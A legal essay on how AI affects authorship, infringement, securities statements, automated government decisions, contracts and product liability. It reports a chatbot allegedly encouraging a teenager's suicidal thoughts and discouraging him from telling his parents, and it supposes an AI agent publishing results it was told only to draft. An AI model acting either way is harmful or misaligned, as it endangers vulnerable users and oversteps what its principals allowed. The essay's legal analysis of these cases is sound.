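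The comparison with dice is also open to doubt. Cire (2025), in *Holes in U.S. Copyright Office's Guidance for AI-Assisted Works*, argues that the Office misunderstood how randomness works in computers and so underestimated how much users control. Image generators typically start from visual noise calculated from a number called a seed. A user who keeps the same seed and changes one word of the prompt can often see what that word does. This gives the user more influence than a dice player has, but being able to reproduce an image exactly doesn't mean the user designed its details.

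Newer technology may matter more than either argument. The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to the technology generally available in January 2025. It notes in its brief that Allen's case does not concern the image models that appeared later that year, which let users edit a picture in plain English. Someone who tells such a model to move a boat left and make its sail red has decided two visible details with words alone. The Office could credit that person with those details without changing its legal test.

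Both sides had finished their written arguments by May 2026, when IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) predicted that the ruling would probably be the first on how much creative direction is enough for copyright. The case was still pending in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). The court reviews only the evidence the Office had when it refused the application, so Allen can't win by revealing his prompts now. If he wins, the Office will probably have to reconsider his application, and could refuse it again for better reasons.

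Ankit Sahni, who sued in California in May 2026, has better records. He photographed a sunset over a building and had an AI program render the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. IP & Media Law Updates suggests his case may be stronger than Allen's because his own photograph is visible in the result, and says it is unclear what the Office could ask him to disclaim. It could ask him to disclaim the brushwork, which the program supplied. A court could compare the photograph with the finished image to see which parts came from Sahni. But he already owns the copyright in the photograph, so the lawsuit matters mainly for what the program added.

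### One poster and its records

Suppose an illustrator types 200 prompts and picks a generated picture of a striped lighthouse above a rough sea. She paints a fisherman and a small boat in the foreground by hand, adds her own four-line verse to the sky, and sharpens the whole image. A café prints the poster on its menus without permission, and she sues. Under the Office's approach, her rights depend on which part the café copied and which files she kept.

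| Part of the poster | Best evidence of who made it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse and sea | The original generated image and the prompts | Not protected |
| Fisherman and boat | The editing file, with each painted layer stored separately, compared with the original image | Protected |
| The verse and its placement | Drafts of the verse and the editing file | Protected |
| Sharpening | The editing file | Probably too slight to protect |

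The generated image is the most useful record because it shows what was there before she started painting. The prompts help her less because they prove that she worked hard, which is irrelevant in American copyright law, and may show that she never mentioned stripes. But if the Colorado court accepts Allen's argument, the prompts could become her main evidence for the lighthouse. If she had uploaded a pencil sketch for the program to follow, it would help her even without that ruling, since the Office protects human drawing that remains visible in the output.

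If she kept only the final image, with its layers merged, the café's lawyers could not tell from it which parts she had painted. She could testify that she painted the fisherman, and a judge might believe her. She could also claim to have painted the lighthouse, and if she had registered the whole poster in time, the café would have to prove her wrong. The presumption therefore gives a dishonest artist a reason to delete the generated image, which an honest artist has a reason to keep.

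### Rules that credit the user

In *Li v. Liu* (November 2023), the Beijing Internet Court recognized a user's copyright in an image he had made with AI. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman, and Liu used it to illustrate a poem online. The court found that Li had made personal aesthetic choices when he selected and ordered his prompts, adjusted the program's settings and revised the results. It awarded him 500 yuan, about $70. On similar facts, the U.S. Copyright Office would probably say that Li had only supplied ideas and approved the result.

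Proof of the creative process matters more under the Chinese approach. In 2025 the same court rejected a claim over a generated picture of a crystal cat pendant because the claimant had no original records of how he made it and offered only a later reconstruction. A claimant in Beijing who deletes the prompts may therefore lose the case, whereas in the United States a timely registration certificate could do much to support a claim without them.

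British law has a rule for works with no human author. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Protection lasts 50 years from the end of the year the work was made. Under this rule, Thaler could have truthfully described his machine's role and still had an arguable claim, so applicants have less reason to conceal what AI did.

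A court would still have to decide who made the arrangements. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma* (2006), an English judge credited the images that appeared during a video game to the person who designed and programmed the game, not the player. A company that trained an image generator might similarly argue that it, not the user, made the arrangements. A claimant might also have to show that the work is original, which courts usually judge by looking for an author's creative choices. In December 2024 the British government proposed abolishing the rule unless a public consultation produced evidence that it was useful.

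In patent law, a human inventor must have *conceived* the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. In 2022 the Federal Circuit, the U.S. appeals court for patents, ruled in another of Thaler's cases that an AI system cannot be an inventor. JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection* (2025) notes the similarity between that ruling and the D.C. Circuit's copyright decision. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office confirmed in November 2025 that the conception test applies to inventions made with AI, and that it regards AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. It withdrew its 2024 guidance, which had used a test for joint inventors, whether the person made a significant contribution.

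Copyright protects expression and not ideas, which defeats prompt writers' claims to authorship. That distinction does not arise in patent law, where the idea itself counts. But the inventor must have had the complete idea, and a chat log may show where it came from. If a chemist asks a model for a compound that blocks a certain enzyme, and the model replies with the full formula and a method for making it, she will have trouble showing that she conceived the compound. If the log no longer exists, the only evidence may be her signed statement that she is the inventor.

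## Rules that look for a human decision

Copyright law protects a poem only if a person wrote it. Liability for copying the poem separately requires that a person or company made the copy. An office worker who photocopies a poem she wrongly believes to be out of copyright has infringed, although she meant no harm and added nothing creative. The rule requires that somebody did the act or made the decision, regardless of intent or originality. This is easy to prove with a photocopier, because someone pressed the button. If a language model reproduces the poem in answer to a vague request for something sad, it is much less clear who made the copy.

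### Who makes the copy

An honest mistake is no defence to direct copyright infringement in the United States. This rule would be harsh on businesses whose machines copy whatever passes through them, so courts have limited who counts as the copier. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a critic of the Church of Scientology posted the Church's writings to an online discussion group. Netcom, which connected the critic's bulletin board to the internet, automatically stored the posts on its servers for eleven days. A federal judge in California held that Netcom had not directly infringed, because direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation". Lawyers call this the *volitional-conduct* requirement.

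The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, applied the idea to television in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). The cable company Cablevision offered a video recorder that kept its recordings on the company's servers. When a customer pressed "record" at home, Cablevision's machines did the copying. The court held that the customer made the copy. It contrasted an employee in a copy shop, who chooses to carry out a customer's request, with a machine that carries out commands automatically.

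The word "volitional" in copyright law's volitional-conduct requirement is misleading. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the Ninth Circuit explained that it means only that the defendant must be the direct cause of the copy, and does not refer to an act of choosing. On that reading, the requirement can be met even if nobody chose the text that the machine copied.

A user who asks a model for the full lyrics of a named song looks much like Cablevision's customer. An article in the National Law Review reasons that the end user might be liable for infringing output because the user's volitional conduct produced it. But Cablevision only passed on programmes that broadcasters had chosen, and the court noted that the company had more control over its video-on-demand service, where it selected the programmes itself. A model's provider selects the training material, and the model outputs the lyrics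 because the provider trained it on them.

The comparison with the recorder fails altogether if the user asks for a new song about leaving home and the model returns a chorus that already exists. Neither the user nor anyone at the provider chose the chorus, and the user may not recognise it. If the law required a person who selected the words, that element would be absent. If it requires only a direct cause, even a court with complete logs has to choose between a user who couldn't have known and a provider whose model answers millions of requests a day.

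Judges in 2025 mostly decided whether complaints about AI output could go forward. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025) reports that in December a New York judge held that publishers could claim infringement in the output of OpenAI's models. Another judge let publishers pursue the AI company Cohere for direct infringement over summaries that allegedly replaced their articles. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), Cohere's program can fetch articles from publishers' sites while it answers a question. With that feature off, the program often responds to a request for a particular article by inventing one under the publisher's name. A record of what the program fetched would make it easy to prove where a copy came from, but would not show whether Cohere or the user made the copy.

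### What *Cox* changed

Who made the copy has mattered more since March 2026. Someone who did not make a copy can still be liable for *contributory infringement*, which means responsibility for another person's infringement. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, record companies sued an internet provider that had kept serving subscribers it knew were sharing music illegally. A jury had awarded them $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Contributory infringement requires intent, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a claimant can show intent only if the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept other forms of liability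 for helping an infringer, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

The law firm Knobbe Martens noted possible implications for generative AI in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, and these are large. If the user makes the copy, the provider of a general-purpose model is usually safe from a contributory claim, because the model is not tailored to infringement and few providers encourage it. A provider that makes the copy itself is directly liable, whatever its intent. After *Cox*, copyright owners therefore have a strong reason to argue that the provider is the copier.

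Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics had trouble with their contributory infringement claim even before *Cox*. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed their first attempt because they had alleged only that unidentified users might ask the Claude model for lyrics. Identifying an actual user was difficult because Anthropic held the records that might do so. The amended claims survived in October 2025 because, according to Loeb & Loeb's later note, the publishers had plausibly alleged that Anthropic knowingly let Claude output lyrics and profited from it. After *Cox*, the allegation of knowledge helps much less. The allegation of profit may still help, because *vicarious* liability does not require knowledge, only that the defendant could have controlled the infringer and gained directly from the infringement.

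The publishers suing Cohere also alleged active inducement. The judge gave weight to Cohere's marketing of its AI as a way to search the web for the latest news, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's Denial of Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Inducement is one of the two routes that *Cox* left open, though advertising access to news falls short of encouraging people to copy it.

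State of mind also affects how much an infringer pays. A court can award up to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was *wilful*, which generally means that the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the possibility. For 500 songs, the maximum rises from $15 million to $75 million. Suppose a provider receives a list of those songs, learns that its model reproduces them, and does nothing. This knowledge does not make the provider a contributory infringer if a court decides that users make the copies, but it could multiply the damages by five if the court decides that the provider makes them.

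### Who makes a statement

The part of Rule 10b-5 that bans false statements applies only to whoever *makes* the statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), investors sued the management company of several mutual funds, alleging that it had helped write prospectuses that gave a false picture of how the funds curbed rapid trading. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the maker of a statement is the person or entity with "ultimate authority" over it, including its content and whether and how to communicate it. The Court compared the management company to a speechwriter, who drafts the words but does not control what the speaker says.

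Suppose a listed company lets an AI agent write its quarterly results and release them without review. The accounts show a profit of $14 million, but the agent announces $40 million. The firm that supplied the model had less control over the statement than a speechwriter would, because it never saw the announcement. The agent cannot be the maker, since the law does not treat it as a person or an entity. That leaves the company, which could have changed the text or held it back. The announcement also went out under the company's name, which the Court in *Janus* regarded as strong evidence of who made a statement.

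The company would probably be the maker even though nobody there had read the announcement, because authority over a statement exists whether or not anyone exercises it. So the *Janus* rule still works fairly well for automated statements, at least against the company, although investors would also have to prove scienter. It is harder to apply to the finance director. She may have set up the agent under a general instruction from the board, and perhaps no document gives any individual the final say over a particular release.

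A supplier that knowingly helped to spread the false figure could still be liable, even though it was not the maker. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), a banker emailed investors false statements whose content his boss had supplied. The Supreme Court held that he could be liable for taking part in a fraudulent scheme because he sent them with intent to defraud.

The company has a better defence if it told the agent only to draft the results and the agent published them anyway. The company would argue that it had authority over the release but never gave permission, and would compare the announcement to a forged press release. The agent's instructions and account permissions should show whether the company allowed it to publish. The Australian Taxation Office won with a similar argument about one of its own letters.

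### A letter without a decision

Joseph Pintarich owed the Office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about $335,000 in interest for late payment. In November 2014 his accountant asked the Office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the official handling the request, discussed payment with both men. He then typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and a computer system generated a letter and sent it without his reading it. In the letter the Office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from a bank and paid on time. The Office later told him it had issued the letter in error, and cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

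In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia who heard the appeal thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich, holding that a decision to cancel interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it. The letter was the outward expression, but Celantano testified that he had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had wrongly believed that he lacked authority over so large a sum, and his note of the conversation recorded that the Office was still considering the request. No one else had considered the request either.

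The required decision was therefore absent, and the evidence that defeated Pintarich came from an employee of the opposing party. Celantano's note makes his account credible. But few people who receive an official letter could find out whether its sender had thought about it, and the majority's rule lets an agency escape a promise by showing that no official had thought about it.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He would have considered whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He saw no difference between Celantano's letter and one that a typist gets wrong and the official who dictated it signs without checking. In his view, an agency should not be able to disown a decision because its official's thoughts differed from the letter sent. Kerr wrote that the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly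 becoming an artefact of the past", and doubted the majority's view that such cases would seldom arise. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

Kerr's objection is stronger for a fully automated system than for Celantano's template, because Celantano had at least thought about the payment date. If a program handles a claim from start to finish, no official thinks about any part of it, so on the majority's test its output would never be a decision unless a statute said so. That might hurt people whose claims the program refuses as well as those it favours, because a person who wants a court to overturn a refusal normally needs a decision to challenge.

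### Statutes that supply the missing decision

Australia's parliament had been passing such statutes long before *Pintarich*. A 2001 provision lets the head of the social security department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*. By 2024 there were 46 provisions of this kind. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) sets out the standard approach for government drafters. A program needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision, and the legislation must name an office-holder or body with ultimate responsibility, usually by providing that the program's decision is taken to be theirs. The decision then doesn't need the mental process that the majority required in *Pintarich*.

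The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled Australians, handles more than 660,000 payment claims a day. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes a power for the scheme's chief executive to use computer programs even where the law calls for someone to exercise discretion, make an evaluative judgment or form "a state of mind". Under this power, whatever the program does counts as the chief executive's own act.

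The chief executive must first publish a procedure that lists circumstances a program can check objectively and fixes the outcome for each. For example, a program could approve a claim for equipment if the item is cheap, appears on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. Any case the procedure does not cover goes to a human. The chief executive makes up their mind in advance, and the program checks whether the facts match. This is a sensible way to automate a state of mind when the program follows written rules. A model that learned from past claims could not easily follow the procedure, because nobody would have fixed the outcome for each set of facts beforehand.

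Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, told a Senate committee that they knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly let computer programs make discretionary decisions. They recommended that the law generally forbid this unless the result clearly benefits the person concerned. The amendments listed in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) did not change the automation rules. The bill has since become law (Federal Register of Legislation, entry for the Act, 2026).

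Someone in Pintarich's position would be better off under these rules, though not entirely safe. If an authorised program approved a claim by mistake, the agency could not say that it had made no decision. But the chief executive could replace the approval with a different decision, backdated to the day of the original. The department presents this power as a safeguard for disabled people. It also acknowledges that the date chosen might harm the person affected, so the power evidently isn't limited to corrections in their favour.

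Most of these provisions cover a single scheme. The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill for a general framework in September 2026, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The government has said it is developing its own framework, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

### A score that was a decision

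The individual in *Pintarich* lost his case because human thought was absent, but under European data protection law its absence can protect the individual. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company that wants to avoid the article therefore has a reason to say that a human made the decision.

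SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the score to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court case, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase the errors. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

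In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score could itself be a decision. The Regulation does not define "decision", and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is an automated decision about the person.

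The court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not have the information. After the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, people must be able to contest the result and have a human intervene.

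Whether a human decided is much easier to prove under this test than under the one in *Pintarich*, because nobody has to establish what a loan officer was thinking. If a bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants who score below a certain number, its records show how strongly it relies on the score, even if an officer signs every refusal. If it refuses 600 after looking at their salaries and savings, the score is harder to describe as decisive. The court did not say how much reliance is enough. The two rulings don't directly conflict, because the courts were interpreting different laws, one about cancelling interest on tax and the other about protecting people from automated judgments.

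### Contracts that nobody reviewed

American contract law dropped the requirement of a human decision for contracts made by electronic agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Minnesota's version (*Automated Transactions*, Minnesota Statutes), two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or agreed. If a bakery's ordering program buys flour from a mill's sales program and nobody reviews the order, both businesses are still bound. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the party it binds.

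These statutes settle only whether a contract can exist. If the bakery's program orders 20,000 kilos by mistake, the bakery needs another rule to escape the contract. The uniform act lets a person who mistypes an order cancel it in some circumstances if the seller's program gave no chance to correct the error, but it doesn't cover errors made by the person's own program. Under the general law of mistake, a party that made an error can often escape only if the other side knew or should have known of it, so someone's state of mind still matters.

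In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange whose platform relied on outside price data. In April 2017 a fault cut off that data. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program with a fallback price for when market data ran short, and the program offered to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's platform accepted while automatically closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

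Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 must have known that nobody would pay such a price except by mistake. No person at B2C2 had known of the trades when they happened. The trial judge decided that for a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, the relevant knowledge was the programmer's when he wrote the program. His reasoning appears in the Society for Computers and Law's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?*

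In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 and extended the period in which the programmer's knowledge counts up to the moment of each contract. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* reports that Quoine had to show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept such an offer, and that he had acted to take advantage of this. Quoine's evidence included an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown", which the programmer sent the morning after the trades. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) explains that the email showed at most what he knew afterwards. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about whether the platform would work,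 not about the price.

The programmer's knowledge was hard to prove, but the court could examine it because he had chosen the price of 10 himself and could explain why. The majority confined its approach to deterministic programs, but determinism may be the wrong dividing line, since a trained neural network can also be deterministic. If B2C2's program had learned from experience to ask 250 times the market rate whenever data ran short, the programmer could have testified truthfully that he had never thought about that price, and Quoine would have lost however obvious the mistake was.

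Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. That test does not require anyone to have chosen the price, so it would work as well for a trained network as for a program with the number 10 written into it.

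## Foreseeability in product liability

American courts already use a test like Mance's when a product injures someone. If a heater sets fire to a curtain, the court asks whether the fire was *foreseeable*, meaning that a reasonable heater maker would have expected fires of that kind. The injured person can use accident reports, engineering journals and rival heaters to help show this, and doesn't have to find out what anyone at the factory was thinking.

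A heater maker that should have foreseen a harm can't defend itself by showing that it was honestly surprised, as a securities trader can. Bathaee nevertheless thought that learning systems would make foreseeability unprovable too.

### Duty, design and proximate cause

Foreseeability can matter at three points in an American product case. A claimant who alleges negligence has to show that the maker owed them a *duty* of care, which in many states depends on whether the maker's conduct created a foreseeable risk to people like them. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), an electricity company's employee marked an area as safe for digging, and a man working there was injured when his trenching machine hit a buried cable. The Florida Supreme Court held that the company owed him a duty because an electricity supplier can expect injuries of that general kind.

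Foreseeability is also part of the main test for a *design defect*. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of American product liability law, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Florida also allows an older test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way, even if the maker could not have foreseen the danger.

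*Proximate cause* limits liability to injuries closely enough connected with the defect. The heater maker is liable for a customer's burns, but not for the injuries of a customer who runs outside to escape the fire and is struck by lightning. The court in *McCain* said that this part of the inquiry requires a closer look at what actually happened. Even so, a defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the injury would happen or how severe it would be.

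### The exact event and the kind of harm

The argument that AI makers escape liability rests on the rule that makers are liable only for foreseeable harm. Developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour, so they can't predict what it will do in a particular case. On this argument, they can't have foreseen the harm when the model does something dangerous.

The rule is correct for most design claims, although Florida's consumer test is an exception. The claim about prediction is also largely true. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of its wolf photographs. In another example, Anthropic's Claude model ran an office vending machine as an experiment and stocked it with cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) treats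 this unpredictability as part of what makes a system AI, since its developers do not entirely determine its behaviour in advance.

An unpredictable act can still cause foreseeable harm. Rane imagines a self-driving car that hits a red-haired jaywalker because its training data contained no red-haired jaywalkers. Nobody would have predicted that failure, but every driver knows that people sometimes jaywalk, so a collision with a jaywalker is foreseeable. Both descriptions of the accident are accurate, and each side in a lawsuit will choose the one that suits it.

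The best way to choose a description of the risk is to look at the precaution that would have prevented the injury. A maker that tested whether its car brakes for people anywhere on the road would have protected the red-haired pedestrian, so the description doesn't need to mention hair. "AI systems sometimes behave strangely" is too broad, because it covers every possible accident and the only precaution against it is not to sell AI systems. The Restatement's design test pushes courts towards a description that is neither too narrow nor too broad, because the claimant has to identify an alternative design that would have reduced the risk.

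### The driver who reached for his phone

The Tesla case *Benavides* shows how a court can find a harm foreseeable without explaining a neural network. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He was pressing the accelerator and going 62 mph, above Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

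In her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the federal court in southern Florida set out what Tesla could have known before the crash. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended that carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them use it anywhere. Tesla's expert admitted that the company could have restricted where the system worked, as General Motors already did with its own. In a Tesla survey, nearly 7 per cent of respondents thought that "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself.

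Tesla also had records of McGee's driving. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", which suspend Autopilot when a driver is inattentive. He often restored Autopilot by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. The claimants' expert, Mary Cummings, couldn't tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed by itself. Bloom let her testify anyway, because under Florida's consumer test an expert can say that a car performed less safely than people would expect without explaining how its systems interact. The claimants therefore didn't have to prove what caused the software's failure, which may have been unprovable.

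Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone had caused the crash. Both sides' experts agreed that an attentive driver would have avoided it, and that McGee was better placed than Tesla to do so in the last five seconds. Bloom replied that an injury can have more than one proximate cause. The claimants argued that makers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that a driver's mistake breaks the chain of causation only if it is bizarre. Their argument is strong here because a car that does much of the driving gives its driver a reason to stop paying attention. A California appeals court also refused to end a case on these grounds against a truck maker that had left an automatic braking system out of some of its trucks (opinion on FindLaw).

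In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and summarises the July brief in which the Chamber argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

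The foreseeability of the crash may matter less in the appeal than the punitive damages, which make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. Florida law allows punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so claimants must again prove something close to a state of mind. Before the trial, Bloom wrote that a jury could find "reckless disregard of human life" (WYSU, 2025). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that the claimants tried the case only on strict liability, which requires no fault, and that the jury made no specific finding about how blameworthy Tesla was. It argues that a maker shouldn't pay punitive damages if it followed industry standards, tried to reduce the danger, or was less to blame than someone else.

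It also helped the victims that they were not driving. If McGee, the driver, had sued, he would have recovered nothing in most states because he was mostly to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been drivers, so blaming the driver, the defence that failed to clear Tesla in *Benavides*, would often defeat a driver's claim even if the harm was entirely foreseeable.

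### Conversations before a suicide

When a death is linked to a chatbot, the person who died is often the user, and the user's own act came between the product and the death. Courts have traditionally regarded suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions, for example when a hospital fails to protect a patient it knows is at risk. The reasoning is that an act can't break the chain if it is the danger the defendant was supposed to guard against.

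Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to characters on its app. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) recounts that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not about the ideas expressed in it. The unpredictability of any particular sentence therefore matters less, because Garcia could criticise the app's age checks or its handling of a distressed child instead. News outlets reported in January 2026 that the parties had agreed to settle, so a jury is unlikely to decide *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

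In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents about them. He died in April 2025. They sued in San Francisco that August, and the case was still under way in March 2026. Their *First Amended Complaint* brings strict liability and negligence claims, each covering the program's design and its lack of warnings.

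OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company pointed to significant risk factors for self-harm that Adam had shown for several years before he used ChatGPT, and said that the program had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These referrals may help OpenAI on causation, but they make it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because the company evidently expected that some of its users would be suicidal.

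Causation is the harder element for the Raines. A court could have every message Adam sent and still not know whether he would have lived if he had never used ChatGPT. The same problem arose in *Benavides*, where Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot. But the claimants only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash. Herbosch compares this uncertainty to medical malpractice, where courts often can't be sure that proper treatment would have saved the patient and have developed ways to decide anyway. The comparison is fair, but doctors have survival statistics for many illnesses, and no equivalent figures exist for teenagers who confide in a chatbot.

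### Makers who test and makers who don't

Rane's paradox is that ordinary people can't foresee how an AI system will go wrong, and the companies that could find out have the least reason to try. A test that reveals a danger also proves that the company knew about it, which can support a claim for punitive damages.

Under the Restatement's official commentary, a seller must carry out reasonable testing, and courts treat it as knowing whatever that testing would have revealed. So a company can't defend itself simply by saying that it never looked for the risk. But the claimant usually has to prove what reasonable testing would have revealed, which is expensive and depends on how much testing was reasonable.

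Suppose a kitchen robot leaves a cloth on a hot ring in 3 of every 10,000 jobs. A maker that runs 1,000 trials has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing this happen at least once, and a maker that runs 10,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. If customers use the robots for a million jobs a year, it will happen about 300 times. Nobody could predict which kitchen would catch fire, but a maker that ran enough trials would know to expect fires. A victim's claim could depend on whether a reasonable maker would have run 1,000 trials or 10,000.

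In the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died in July 2025, alleges that OpenAI compressed its safety testing into a single week. She quotes an employee who said that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. If she can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it did what a reasonable maker would have done to find the dangers.

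Published test results make foreseeability easier to prove. Under the Restatement's commentary, foreseeability depends on what makers of that kind of product knew or should have known, so one company's report can make a danger foreseeable for its rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety reports on their main models that describe, in some detail, tests of how the models might go wrong, although Rane claims that these companies publish no such tests. A small company that builds a companion app on one of these models would find it hard to claim that it had no warning. Publishing also puts a company at more legal risk than testing in secret or barely testing at all.

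Rane proposes two presumptions to change the incentives. Courts would presume that an AI system behaves less predictably than a person and should not be used for decisions that could seriously harm people. A company could rebut these presumptions by publishing thorough tests, letting independent experts repeat them on a realistic sample of uses, and having the system reviewed again before anyone used it for a new purpose. Judges would ask whether the company had hidden bad results and whether a person could have overridden the system.

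The questions for judges are useful, and a court could use them to decide whether testing was reasonable without adopting any new presumption. The presumptions are too broad. If general unpredictability is enough to make a harm foreseeable, a maker is liable for almost anything its system does, and a court might as well impose strict liability openly. The presumption against risky uses would also apply to a self-driving car that crashed less often than human drivers, until its maker rebutted it. Rane also expects companies to share test results because this would reduce their responsibility for later accidents. Reduced responsibility may be reasonable toward a business customer who reads the report and can choose another product, but it would be unfair to a pedestrian.

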